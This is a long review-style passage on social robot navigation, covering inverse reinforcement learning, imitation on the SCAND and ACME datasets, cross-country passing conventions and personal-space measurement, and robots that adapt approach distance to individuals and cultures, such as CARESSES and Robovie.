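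With the Freiburg features, a wider gap always lowers the cost because closeness is 1 / distance². The model therefore can't represent someone who is fully satisfied at 60 cm, and its answer for the lobby would come from this formula rather than from the data.

The difficulty applies to inverse reinforcement learning in general. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect knowledge of behaviour in one environment leaves the costs undetermined. Suppose a map has n squares and k possible moves from each, giving n × k costs to find. The probabilities of the moves from each square must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns. A corridor 2 m wide and 10 m long, divided into 5 cm squares, would have 8,000 unknowns.

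Describing costs by five features instead of thousands of separate numbers shrinks the problem, but it requires trusting the features. The other remedy is to observe the same people in a different environment. Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different environments determine the costs up to a constant. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner choose the environments. In their simulated mazes, where the largest reward was 10, the best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square. Moving the walls and observing again reduced the error.

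The most useful data on spacing would therefore come from the same kind of people in corridors of several widths. Recording what they give up for more room would also help. Someone who wants 120 cm of space may wait at a doorway or turn sideways, which someone content with 60 cm has no reason to do.

Researchers also have to check what actually limits people's movement. In *Body-rotation behavior of pedestrians for collision avoidance in passing and cross flow* (2019), people passed each other in corridors of different widths, but they could lean over the edges. In the narrowest corridor, 60 cm wide, they apparently pushed their shoulders past the edge. A program that treated the edge as a wall would have underestimated how much room they had.

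How people move after passing each other is a poorer clue to how much room they want. *Physics-based modeling and data representation of pedestrian pairwise interactions* (2018) reports that people walking in opposite directions kept the same sideways distance once they had passed. The rare pairs who came very close drifted slightly farther apart, possibly from momentum. Even people who want more room have little reason to move over once the other person is behind them.

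The most direct method is to let people set the distance. Kollmitz, Koller and colleagues had people push on a robot's force-sensitive shell to show how they wanted it to pass, and a program learned costs from the pushes. The room has to be wide enough for people to push the robot as far away as they like. The data and code are in the repository *learning nav irl*.

It can also be unclear whether people avoid something because it is undesirable or because it is forbidden. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) looks for prohibitions that would make the recorded behaviour more likely. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, also separate constraints that everyone shares from the preferences of individuals, which is close to separating norms from preferences. But if every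 recording comes from the same narrow corridor, the walls could still be the reason everyone passes at 60 cm.

### Copying a human driver

Direct imitation trains a policy to do what a person did, without first learning a social cost. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a network learns to turn the robot's sensor readings into steering and speed commands that match a human driver's as closely as possible.

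The best-known recordings for this purpose are in SCAND, which Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) describe in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, drove a wheeled robot and a four-legged one around the University of Texas at Austin. They recorded 8.7 hours and 25 miles of driving in 138 trips, some through football crowds. The team labelled each trip with the situations it contained. Seventy-four trips included moving with the flow of people, but only 14 included overtaking and only six included a blind corner.

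The driver walked about 2 m behind the robot throughout, so pedestrians may have treated it differently from a robot on its own. The recordings also contain the drivers' own habits, and drivers' habits differed between countries in the telepresence experiment. Karnan and colleagues warn that the data may have regional biases, such as keeping right and overtaking on the left. *ACME*, by Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), addresses that problem with recordings from five countries.

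Drivers differed even within one campus. The team trained a network to tell two of them apart on the same route. It was right about 74% of the time from ten seconds of data, compared with 50% for guessing. The team concluded that there is more than one acceptable way to drive. However, the test used only four trips, and the network may have relied partly on how each driver handled the joystick, which pedestrians wouldn't notice.

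In a first trial of a policy trained on SCAND, fourteen people met the four-legged robot while standing still and while walking towards it. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the policy 4.39 for considerateness and 4.71 for safety, against 2.86 and 2.89 for move_base, a standard planner with no social rules. The result shows that imitation beats having no social behaviour in two simple encounters, but not that it beats a hand-written social cost.

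### How often the ordinary planner was already right

In *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023) used SCAND to estimate how much there was to learn. They replayed the recordings, gave four conventional planners the same goal 10 m ahead, and measured how far each planned path strayed from the one the human had driven. Their measure, the Hausdorff distance, is the largest gap between any point on one path and the nearest point on the other.

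In over 80% of the situations, move_base stayed within 1 m of the human driver's path. It had no social rules, yet it matched the drivers better than the three planners that did. In about 5% of situations, the planners strayed by more than 3 m. Many of the 50 such cases the team examined required an understanding of the scene. In one, the robot had to approach a queue slowly and expect people to let it through.

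This suggests that a designer needs learning mainly for unusual situations, at least for choosing a route. It is much weaker evidence about spacing, because 1 m is a generous margin. In the 2 m corridor, a robot that drives down the middle and passes 10 cm from the walker stays within 60 cm of the path of one that moves over and leaves 70 cm, so the two paths would count as a good match. Raj and colleagues also acknowledge that the human's path may not be the only acceptable one, so some of the planners' apparent errors may not have bothered anybody.

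Behaviour cloning matched the drivers better than move_base on SCAND itself, but became much worse in situations that the team staged in a laboratory, while move_base did about as well as before. The team therefore built a hybrid. It normally uses move_base and switches to the cloned policy when a classifier predicts that move_base will stray from what a human would do. Ten people rated each type of encounter:

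| Robot and encounter | move_base | Cloned policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled, head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | **4.04** |
| Wheeled, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | **4.06** |
| Wheeled, doorway | **4.08** | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Legged, head-on | **3.73** | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Legged, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | **3.48** |
| Legged, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | **3.82** |

The cloned policy scored below move_base in three of the six encounters. One of these was a head-on meeting with the legged robot in Austin, much like the encounter in which the first SCAND trial found a large advantage for cloning. The two trials used different networks and questionnaires, but the reversal suggests that the earlier success depended on details of the set-up.

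The hybrid used learning to handle unusual encounters and a fixed rule to guard against collisions. It had the highest score in four encounters and was close to the best in the other two. For each robot and location, the team had to set by hand how readily the hybrid switched planners and how near an obstacle had to be before move_base took over.

### Better imitation from the same recordings

Some of the weakness of cloning comes from how researchers train the network. Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Ratatouille*, recorded 11 hours of driving on a busy university campus, much of it between classes. They then trained a plain cloned policy and an improved one on the same data. In simulation, the improved policy completed 98% of runs successfully, against 28% for the plain one. With real people the gap was smaller:

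| Policy | Successful runs | Collisions per metre |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 38% | 0.06 |
| Improved cloning | 79% | 0.01 |
| SCAND method | 25% | 0.08 |

Each policy had 24 real runs, so the improved policy's true success rate could be from about 60% to 91%. The robot still occasionally clipped people while turning, so it would need a separate safety layer before operating unsupervised in a corridor.

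For 73% of the recorded time, the robot followed its planned path and the human didn't intervene, which supports the point that most driving needs no social skill. A network can score well on such data while ignoring people, so the team limited how much of the network could represent the path.

Another known weakness is that errors build up. A small steering mistake takes the robot somewhere the human driver never went, where it has no example to follow and so makes a larger mistake. *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* (Kartal, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by training a network on whole trajectories instead of single commands. The network also represents the crowd as a graph whose links show which pedestrians are most relevant to the robot. In simulation and on real recordings, the network outperformed earlier data-driven methods.

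None of this shows that the robots keep an acceptable distance. Han and colleagues deliberately left distance out of their scores because someone walking beside a robot may be close to it without being uncomfortable. That is a good reason not to treat every close approach as a failure, but a policy that avoided all collisions could still get full marks if it passed every stranger at 15 cm.

Their training method also affects which side the robot passes on. To double their data, they added a left-right mirror image of every recording, which was one of the three changes that helped most. But if the driver had passed people on the right 90% of the time, the combined data would show 50% on each side, and the local convention would be lost. The robot could still respond to someone who had already moved over, but it would have no reason to choose the customary side first. Han and colleagues suggest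 a network that always treats mirror images alike, which would make the loss permanent. To keep both the extra data and the convention, a designer would have to add the passing side as a separate setting for each place.

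## ACME: robot and pedestrian recordings from five countries

A designer who wants to set the passing side for each place, or have a robot learn it, needs recordings from places with different habits. SCAND doesn't have them because Karnan and colleagues recorded it around a single campus in Texas. In July 2026, Marpally and colleagues described the ACME collection. Eight teams in Singapore, Japan, the United States, Spain and Germany recorded 29.35 hours of data from human-controlled robots and 43.5 hours of pedestrian movement from overhead cameras.

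| Site | Robot | Robot hours | Overhead hours | Pedestrian tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National University of Singapore | Robot dog | 6.54 | 10.01 | 31,848 |
| Miraikan science museum, Japan | Suitcase robot | 7.53 | 12.39 | 21,322 |
| Keio University, Japan | Suitcase robot | 1.35 | 3.84 | 5,095 |
| Carnegie Mellon University, US | Suitcase robot | 1.56 | 2.65 | 1,987 |
| University of Michigan, US | Stretch 2 service robot | 3.20 | 5.10 | 3,728 |
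| George Mason University, US | Four-wheeled rover | 3.45 | 2.30 | 3,186 |
| University of Extremadura, Spain | Shadow service robot | 3.29 | none | none |
| University of Bonn, Germany | Robot dog | 2.43 | 7.27 | 4,892 |

The Spanish team had no overhead camera, so the findings about pedestrians cover only four countries. Nearly three-quarters of the pedestrian tracks come from two sites, the Singapore campus and the Miraikan museum.

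### How the teams made the recordings

Each operator chose a goal, drove the robot there and marked where the trip began and ended. Operators discarded a trip if, for example, the robot malfunctioned or a passer-by came over to talk to them. The trips last 35 seconds on average, compared with nearly four minutes in SCAND, because the teams wanted short encounters in busy corridors, at corners and in crowds.

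Operators with a remote control stayed as far away as they safely could, so that pedestrians would think the robot was driving itself. For the suitcase robots at Miraikan, Keio and Carnegie Mellon, the operator instead walked along holding the robot's handle.

Annotators labelled each robot trip with the situations it contained. They labelled oncoming pedestrians 2,234 times, blind corners 536 times and overtaking 251 times. In the overhead views, they marked out open areas, wide corridors (four to five people wide) and narrow corridors (one to two people wide), among other types of space.

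A tracking program followed the pedestrians in the overhead video, and people checked its tracks at ten frames per second. They added pedestrians the program had missed and corrected tracks that mixed up two people who crossed paths. To convert pixels into metres, most teams laid a poster-sized marker on the ground, while two teams measured fixed points such as the corners of floor tiles. Marpally and colleagues acknowledge that the markers introduce some inaccuracy. If one site's conversion were off by 5%, a distance of 2.5 m would be wrong by about 12 cm, and the error could be mistaken for a local habit.

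The paper is under review at *The International Journal of Robotics Research*, and the team won't revise the preprint during the review. Reviewers have private access to the data, which the team plans to publish on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. The data doesn't appear to be public yet, so other researchers probably can't check the results. Miraikan, Bonn and Extremadura have to mask people's whole bodies in the video, so even after the release it will be hard to compare the age or gender of pedestrians across sites.

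### Which side people pass on

To determine which side people passed on, Marpally and colleagues took every pair of moving pedestrians who came within 4 m of each other and found the moment when the two were closest. They then recorded where one person was relative to the other's walking direction. When two people pass on the right, each is on the other's left.

In Bonn and at the three American sites, people mostly passed on the right. In Singapore and at Miraikan, they tended to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors, but less clearly in narrow corridors. These preferences match the side of the road people drive on in each country. The paper presents the results as charts, without percentages or significance tests.

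The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Doors, stairs and signs can lead people to keep to one side in a particular building, but if such features made the side random at each of these six sites, the chance of all six matching the local driving side would be only 1 in 64. Crowding or an outdoor setting might weaken a habit of keeping left, but neither is likely to reverse it. The direction of passing is ACME's most convincing cultural finding.

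It also fits *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009), which measured a bias towards one side in head-on encounters and interpreted it as a convention that can differ between regions.

The weak preference in the crowded Asian corridors is harder to interpret, partly because of how the team measured it. When one person overtakes another, or two friends walk side by side, one has the other on the left and the other has them on the right. Such pairs split evenly between the two sides, whatever the local convention. If p is the share of side-by-side encounters in which people are walking in opposite directions, and 90% of those follow the convention, the share of all encounters that appears to follow it is

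0.9p + 0.5(1 − p)

This gives 82% when p is 0.8 and 66% when p is 0.4, although people's habits are the same in both cases. Marpally and colleagues report that people in their busier locations often followed each other closely in lanes. More of the pairs there may have been walking the same way, which would make the convention look weaker than it is.

Crowding may also change which side people pass on. In *Go left or right?* (2019), participants stood around a circle and walked to the opposite side. Most went round others on the right, but fewer did so as the 5 m circle became more crowded, while the share stayed almost constant in the 10 m circle. The 2009 experiments suggest the opposite effect, since the bias was much stronger when both people had to adjust to each other. A robot in a packed Tokyo corridor may therefore still need to follow the convention, because pedestrians there might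 follow it whenever they have a choice.

### Distances in front and to the side

Marpally and colleagues used the same moments of closest approach to estimate personal space. For each direction around a pedestrian, they averaged the distance to everyone who was closest in that direction. In open areas, the distance in front was similar across sites, but slightly smaller in Germany and slightly larger in the United States. The distance in front was larger in corridors in the United States and Singapore, nearly 2.5 m. The distance to the side was smaller in corridors than in open areas.

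The average distance in front mostly describes how far people stay behind someone they are following. Someone who is straight ahead at the closest moment is usually walking the same way, or has stopped or turned off. Two people walking in opposite directions are closest when they are side by side, so the distance in front doesn't measure how close people let someone approach them face to face.

The average distance also depends on the 4 m limit. If people all walked the same way at the same speed, spread out evenly and ignoring each other, the average distance to those within 4 m would be about 2.7 m in an open area and 2 m in a very narrow corridor. The 2.5 m from the American and Singaporean corridors lies between these figures, so it could arise even if nobody cared how closely they followed.

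Groups did differ in the single-file experiments, where researchers controlled the crowding. *Properties of pedestrians walking in line* gives a minimum space of 0.45 m for the French walkers, about twice the Indian figure. Differences of this size would be hard to find in ACME's averages, which include many pairs who are several metres apart, so the similar distances in open areas are weak evidence that people in these countries want the same amount of room. For Germans and Americans, though, the 42-country survey would predict little difference, since both said they wanted about 90 cm from a stranger.

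The walls can explain the smaller side distances in corridors. In an open area, two people who ignored each other might pass at any distance up to the 4 m limit, or 2 m on average. In a corridor 2 m wide, the walls keep their centres within about 1.2 m of each other, so the average has to fall whether or not people mind being closer. Marpally and colleagues write that pedestrians appear to tolerate smaller side clearances in tight spaces, which may be true. They also warn against attributing differences between sites to culture, because corridor widths vary within each category.

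Crowding limits people's choices in the same way, so closest approach reflects their preferences only where they had room to act on them.

### Country or site?

Germany and Singapore each have one site with overhead recordings, Japan has two and the United States three. The paper also compares each type of space only where a site had enough tracks of people using it:

| Country | Open areas | Wide corridors | Narrow corridors |
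|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Singapore campus | Singapore campus | Singapore campus |
| Japan | Miraikan, Keio | Miraikan | Miraikan |
| United States | Michigan | Carnegie Mellon, George Mason, Michigan | Carnegie Mellon |
| Germany | Bonn | none | none |

All of the German recordings were made outdoors, in open areas on one campus in Bonn, so every comparison of Germany with another country depends on those areas. The only Japanese data from narrow corridors come from a museum, where visitors stroll and stop to look at exhibits, while the only American corridor data come from a campus. The Singaporean and Japanese sites were also busier than the American and German ones, so a difference between "Asian" and "Western" distances in ACME could equally be a difference between crowded and uncrowded places.

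People at the same site walked at similar speeds in corridors and open areas, but speeds differed between sites. Marpally and colleagues conclude that culture and general features of the location influence speed more than layout does. The data support the claim about location, since the fastest walkers were in Bonn and Singapore, where many or all of the recordings were outdoors, and the museum visitors were among the slowest. Culture might also contribute, but the comparison does not separate its effect from the effects of these conditions.

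The robot recordings are also harder to compare because the robot and the operator change with the country. Four teams logged requests for people to move. The remote-controlled robots in Singapore and Spain could play "Excuse me", "Please give way" or "Attention, robot here" through a speaker. The Japanese operators said "Excuse me" themselves and pressed a button to log it. They made far fewer requests than the robots in Singapore and Spain, although the amount of recording was similar. Marpally and colleagues explain that the Japanese operators were holding the robot and were good at steering through crowds, while remote operators had less control and relied more on speech. The difference therefore may not reflect Japanese reserve. Pedestrians in Japan also reacted mainly to the person with the suitcase, so the Japanese data contain few encounters with what looked like an independent robot.

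One important difference can undermine a comparison even when most of these conditions match. In *Bi3*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Toulouse, France. Pairs of people carried blocks across a 3.5 m square to build towers while a robot drove between the workstations, using five control methods in turn. In Toulouse, the robot stayed farther from people, moved faster and took less direct paths. But the Ann Arbor robot was slim and weighed 24.5 kg, while the Toulouse robot was twice as wide and nine times as heavy. Stratton and colleagues say they can't attribute the differences specifically to culture or to the robot.

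Their ratings have the same limitation. The control method that predicted people's movements with a neural network scored worst of the five for discomfort in Ann Arbor, at 3.00 on a nine-point scale, and best in Toulouse, at 2.28. The order in Ann Arbor could easily be due to chance, because all five methods scored between 2.73 and 3.00 there and the scores came from only 17 people. The difference between the cities therefore may not reflect a cultural disagreement about how a robot should move.

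### Why ViNT does worse on ACME

Marpally and colleagues also tested the existing navigation networks ViNT and NoMaD on the new recordings. Both networks take recent camera images and a picture of the goal, then predict the robot's next few positions. The table gives their average final error, which is the distance between the last predicted position and where the human demonstrator went.

| Recordings | ViNT | NoMaD |
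|---|---|---|
| SCAND | 0.46 m | 0.79 m |
| MuSoHu | 0.83 m | 1.53 m |
| ACME | 0.85 m | 1.44 m |

ViNT's error is almost twice as large on ACME as on SCAND, but most of the increase appears between two datasets recorded in the United States. The error rises by 0.37 m between SCAND and MuSoHu, which Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation*, recorded on the George Mason campus in Virginia and in and around Washington, D.C. It rises by only another 0.02 m between MuSoHu and ACME, so the gap is not evidence that a network trained in Texas fails in Tokyo. NoMaD does slightly worse on the American recordings than on those from five countries.

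At least part of the gap exists because both networks were working with places and cameras already included in their training data. *ViNT* (2023), which introduced the network, reports training it on 80 hours of recordings from 11 collections, including about five hours from the two SCAND robots. Marpally and colleagues note that NoMaD's training data also included SCAND.

Another difference is that all of ViNT's training data came from robots and vehicles, while MuSoHu contains no robots. Thirteen people walked about 100 km in 20 hours, wearing a helmet with a laser scanner and cameras. According to the project's website, George Mason University's *Multi-Modal Social Human Navigation Dataset (MuSoHu)*, these sensors are higher than those on most robots and move up and down with each step. Some of ViNT's error on MuSoHu probably comes from the unfamiliar camera height.

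In many places, MuSoHu participants walked the same route three times, once casually, once at a neutral pace and once in a rush. Nguyen and colleagues expected speed and distance from others to vary with how hurried the walker was. In ACME, too, students on their way to a lecture and visitors looking at exhibits may leave different gaps for reasons unrelated to their country.

The paper gives a single error for all of ACME, and 28% of the dataset's robot hours are American. Separate errors for each site would be more informative. The George Mason team used the same models of camera and laser scanner on a helmet for MuSoHu and on a rover for ACME. If ViNT did much better on the rover recordings than on the helmet recordings, the helmet would account for much of the gap. If it did equally badly on both, unfamiliar places would be the more likely cause.

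A conventional planner also failed about twice as often per minute on ACME as on SCAND when Marpally and colleagues repeatedly gave it a goal 5 m ahead on the human's path. The main cause was a pedestrian standing on the goal, which happens in crowds in any country.

### Predicting where pedestrians will go

The overhead recordings provided a similar test for programs that predict pedestrians' paths. Marpally and colleagues trained five such programs on ETH and UCY, two older collections that together contain about 40 minutes of mostly outdoor recordings, including the hotel entrance that the Freiburg team used. Each program received 3.2 seconds of a person's walk and made 20 predictions of the next 4.8 seconds. Only the best prediction counted.

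The newest program, MoFlow, had an average error of 0.21 m on ETH and UCY and 0.31 m on ACME. The other four also did worse on ACME, by 0.06 to 0.17 m. When the team counted only people who were moving, MoFlow's error on ACME rose to 0.54 m.

That last change raised the error by 0.23 m, more than twice the increase from switching to ACME, even though it involved no new country. Errors are near zero for people who stand still, so an overall error of 0.31 m implies that only about 57% of the cases involved someone moving (0.31 / 0.54). If a site had the same error for walkers but 80% of its people were standing, its overall error would be about 0.11 m, and its pedestrians would look more predictable than those in ETH and UCY.

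Counting only walkers makes the comparison with ETH and UCY fairer, because most people in those recordings are moving, and it widens the gap. Culture could explain this, but so could the setting. The programs had trained on similar outdoor scenes from ETH and UCY, whereas much of ACME comes from corridors, a museum and other places where people stop and change direction. As with ViNT, the paper doesn't report errors separately for each country, so a program that did badly on museum visitors in Japan and well on students in Michigan could have the same overall error as one that performed equally everywhere.

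### Training in one country and testing in another

ACME could support a more direct test, which is to train a predictor on recordings from one country and try it on another. Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, did this with matched conditions. Sixty people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo put on virtual-reality headsets and crossed the same virtual street on foot. Behaviour differed, with a median wait before crossing away from a zebra crossing of 9.5 seconds in Germany and 12.7 in Japan. The best model's average error in predicting a person's path was nevertheless almost the same whichever country it had trained on:

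| Training data | Tested on Germans | Tested on Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Same country | 42.7 cm | 46.5 cm |
| Other country | 43.8 cm | 46.8 cm |
| Both countries | 41.6 cm | 44.9 cm |

For people who were not in the training data, using the other country's data increased the prediction error by about 1 cm at most, and pooling the data gave the lowest error. When the same people's crossings could appear in both training and testing, the apparent increase rose to between 2.6 and 3.7 cm, presumably because the home country's model had already been fitted to those people's habits. Tests on ACME's clips would need to guard against the same overlap by holding back whole recording sessions.

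The country mattered more when the model had less information. Before a person stepped onto the road, a model trained on data from Germany was off by 1.01 m for Japanese participants, compared with 0.85 m for one trained on data from Japan. At that point, the model had to predict both whether the person would use the zebra crossing and how they would walk. A robot changing lanes early faces a similar problem, since it must predict which side someone will take before they move.

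ACME's wide-corridor recordings are the best material for such a test because they come from three American sites as well as Singapore and Miraikan. Researchers could select clips with similar corridor widths and equal numbers of moving people per square metre. Crowding varied widely in both Singapore and Michigan, so some clips should match. Each site should also supply the same amount of training data, or Singapore's 31,848 tracks would give it an advantage over Carnegie Mellon's 1,987.

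The American sites would show how much worse a model does in a new building in the same country. If a model trained in Michigan did 5 cm worse at Carnegie Mellon and 6 cm worse in Singapore, nearly all of the loss in Singapore would come from moving to a new site. If it did 5 cm worse at Carnegie Mellon but 20 cm worse in Singapore, a cultural explanation would be more plausible, though recordings from other places in Singapore would be needed to confirm it.

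Clearance needs a separate comparison because a predictor can fail for many reasons. *Physics-based modeling and data representation of pedestrian pairwise interactions* measures the sideways distance between two people walking in opposite directions as they pass each other. Using this measure on the matched clips would exclude followers and friends walking together, who distort ACME's averages.

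The most closely matched robots are the suitcase robots in Pittsburgh and Japan, and the robot dogs in Bonn and Singapore. The dogs are the more useful pair for studying how pedestrians react to a robot, because remote operators drove both and people in the two cities keep to opposite sides when walking.

To isolate the effect of the passing side, researchers could then test the Michigan model on the Singapore clips twice, once as recorded and once mirrored left to right. If mirroring removed most of the extra error, a robot using the model would need little more than a new passing side to predict how people move in Singapore. If the error stayed the same, researchers would have to look for the cause in how people there space themselves, how fast they walk or how the building's layout affects their paths.

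## Robots that adjust to a person, a group or a place

A robot trained on recordings from Singapore starts out following the average habits of the people recorded, whoever it meets. To suit a particular person, it has to detect when they are uncomfortable, let them say so, or have information about them in advance. Researchers have tried all three, mostly with robots that approach someone to talk or help.

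### Watching for discomfort

When two people talk, each adjusts distance and eye contact to suit the other, mostly without noticing. *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction* (Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues, 2008) describes a way for a humanoid robot called Robovie to make similar adjustments. The robot had six settings. Three were distances for intimate, personal and social interactions, and the others were how much it met the person's gaze, how long it paused before a gesture and how fast it moved.

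The robot treated shifting about and looking away as signs of discomfort, so its settings scored higher when sensors showed that the person moved less and looked at its face for longer. It learned by a policy-gradient method. In each round, the robot tried several variants of its current settings, with each setting slightly raised, slightly lowered or left alone at random. For each setting, the program compared the average score of the variants that raised it with that of the variants that lowered it. It then moved all six settings a little in the better direction and started the next round from there.

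Suppose the robot talks to someone from 1 m away. If variants at 85 cm average 40 points and variants at 115 cm average 70, the robot starts the next round slightly farther away. Because each variant changes several settings at once, the robot can also learn from the same few trials whether the person prefers slower gestures. Trying every combination of three levels for six settings would take 3⁶ = 729 trials.

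Fifteen people each spent about half an hour with the robot. For most of them, at least some settings came close to their stated preferences within 15 to 20 minutes. The method failed for three people who didn't look away or move, however badly the robot behaved, even though they let the experimenter know they were uncomfortable. The team left those three out of the results.

Twenty minutes may be acceptable for a robot that will stay in someone's home, but an encounter in a corridor lasts a few seconds. The three failures are a more serious problem, because the robot couldn't tell politeness from contentment. Suppose that one person in five never shows discomfort, as in this experiment, and that the robot is as likely to be too close as not. If the person doesn't react, the chance that it is too close falls from 50% to

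(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

or 17%. It stays there however often the robot repeats the approach, since the same people keep still every time.

In a country where half of all people hide their discomfort, the figure would be 33%. A robot that learned only from reactions would come closer to people there, and its records would make it look as if they like to stand close. Someone in a low armchair may also be unable to move away. Under a safer rule, the robot would treat a step back as strong evidence of discomfort and stillness as weak evidence of comfort, and would never move closer merely because nobody had objected.

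### Telling the robot that it is too close

Spoken corrections remove some of this guesswork. *Adapting approaching proxemics of a service robot based on physical user behavior* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2022) combined them with a rough measure of the person's activity. The robot watched someone for ten seconds with a depth camera that tracked the body's joints, and recorded how far any joint reached from the middle of the body and how fast any joint moved. A small network of rules turned these two numbers into a stopping distance, so the robot generally stayed farther from someone exercising than from someone reading.

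After each approach, the person could say "too close" or "too far". The program treated either phrase as an error of about a third of the current distance. When the robot stopped 55 cm from a participant who was reading, and the participant said "too far", the program recorded an error of 18 cm and lowered the distances attached to the rules it had just used. If the person said nothing, the program assumed the distance was right.

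Eighteen students and staff, all from South Asian cultural backgrounds, tried this version and one with fixed rules. Half started with each version, and the team didn't tell them which was which. The robot approached each person 20 times per version while they read, talked on the phone, exercised or typed. In the first ten approaches, people considered the distance right about 40% of the time with both versions. In the last ten, this rose to 71% with the learning version, while the fixed version showed no comparable improvement.

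This result is weaker support for adapting to individuals than it looks, because the fixed version kept its starting rules, which the designers had chosen by judgement and which were wrong most of the time. If nearly everyone wanted the robot closer, a single better default might have worked as well as personal learning. To find out, researchers would have to average the final settings of all 18 people and test that average as a fixed version, but Samarakoon and colleagues give the learned settings of only one participant.

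That participant's record also shows why one preferred distance per person isn't enough. The reader called 55 cm too far and, ten approaches later, called 56 cm too close. The reader's farthest joint was 38 cm from the middle of the body the first time and 54 cm the second. The robot measured its distance from the body's centre, so it may have stopped almost against an outstretched leg.

### Starting from a culture and correcting for the person

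A robot that gets six of its first ten approaches wrong needs a better first guess. CARESSES, a joint European and Japanese project on care robots for older people, based that guess on the person's culture. In *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots*, Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017) distinguish a bottom-up method, which learns from individuals, from a top-down method, which starts from information about a nation. The bottom-up method takes a long time or a lot of data. The top-down method is faster but risks prejudice and stereotypes, as Khaliq, Köckemann and colleagues (2018) warn in *Culturally aware Planning and Execution of Robot Actions*. CARESSES started with national information and then corrected its guesses by learning from each person.

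*Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots* (Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues, 2019) explains how the robot stored its guesses about people's habits and preferences. For each culture, every habit or preference has a "likeliness" between 0 and 1, the estimated chance that it applies to someone from that culture. Precise statistics are rare, so experts could instead choose from five levels, from very low (0.05) to very high (0.7). A second layer holds what the robot has learned about the individual, and the robot uses this instead of the cultural estimate wherever there is an entry.

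One of these preferences was approach distance. The most likely setting for British users was a long distance, and the robot could check it by asking "Is it ok if I stand this close to you?" According to Khaliq and colleagues, the planner looked up the distance in the knowledge base whenever it planned an approach, and contained no cultural information itself. Some customs also changed the plan. For example, where people consider it rude to hand something over with one hand, the robot needs both hands free, so it can't carry a second object.

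The knowledge base also linked preferences through a Bayesian network, a probability model that updates related guesses when new evidence arrives. If a user says that she eats ham and cheese for breakfast, the network raises the probability that German habits fit her. In principle, that answer could then change how close the robot comes to her. These links may help the robot learn faster, but they can also lead it to apply a national stereotype to a user because of a single answer.

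### Three reactions from one person

A simpler calculation shows how much the cultural starting point is worth. Suppose a robot approaches a woman in Croatia to talk to her. The 42-country survey gives a first guess of 109 cm, with a standard deviation of 29 cm between individuals. Each time the robot stops, she steps back or leans in until the gap suits her. Her reactions aren't exact, so suppose that they typically miss her true preference by 20 cm. The robot updates its guess by

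new guess = old guess + w · (observed gap − old guess)

where

w = s² / (s² + 20²)

and s is the robot's current uncertainty in centimetres. The less certain the robot is, the more weight it gives to her reaction. After each update, s² shrinks by the factor 1 − w.

| | Observed gap | Weight w | Best guess | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before they meet | none | none | 109 cm | 29 cm |
| First reaction | 75 cm | 0.68 | 86 cm | 16 cm |
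| Second reaction | 90 cm | 0.40 | 88 cm | 13 cm |
| Third reaction | 84 cm | 0.29 | 87 cm | 11 cm |

If the robot had known nothing about her country, it could have started from about 1 m, with an uncertainty of 32 cm. The same three reactions would have brought it to 85 cm instead of 87 cm. The 3 cm advantage of knowing her country shrinks to half a centimetre after her first reaction.

The robot's estimate of a person's preferred distance depends on how clearly that person reacts. If the reactions were typically off by 60 cm from the true preference, the country average would still make up more than half of the estimate after three reactions. If the person were too polite to move, a robot that treated staying still as approval would record its own stopping distance as the person's preference.

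Guessing someone's nationality from her appearance is hard to justify when the benefit is so small. Even if the robot's starting guess about distance were 30 cm off, its guess after three reactions would shift by only about 4 cm. In a script that nursing experts wrote for CARESSES, the robot sees that Mrs Chakrabarti is wearing a sari, infers that she is Indian and greets her with a Namaste, a slight bow with the palms together. The guess is right in the script, but a robot could make the same guess about a woman from Birmingham who was wearing a sari to a wedding. It would then insult her in the first few seconds, before it had learned anything about her.

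CARESSES answers the charge of stereotyping by saying that its cultural knowledge is only a probability. *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (2017) calls national culture a "hint" about the person's identity. In *Diversity-aware social robots meet people*, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2022) propose extending the method to age, gender and disability, but they haven't tested this. The robot would start with what is common in several groups and then learn how the individual differs. One of their imagined users, Michele, has a paralysed left arm, and his robot always approaches from the right and leaves room for his wheelchair. However, both behaviours depend on facts about Michele that he or his daughter could tell the robot, and most people with a disability would need something else.

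### The trial in care homes

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested the finished system in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Of the 33 residents who completed the trial, 15 identified as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese. The team randomly assigned residents to the full system, a limited version or their usual care. Both versions ran on Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 m tall, which spent up to 18 hours with each resident over two weeks.

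The full version started with knowledge about the resident's culture. The limited one started with generic guesses, so it might ask an English resident about sumo wrestling, but it also learned from the answers. The table gives average scores for emotional wellbeing, where 100 is best.

| Group | Residents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cultural version | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| Limited version | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
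| Usual care, no robot | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 |

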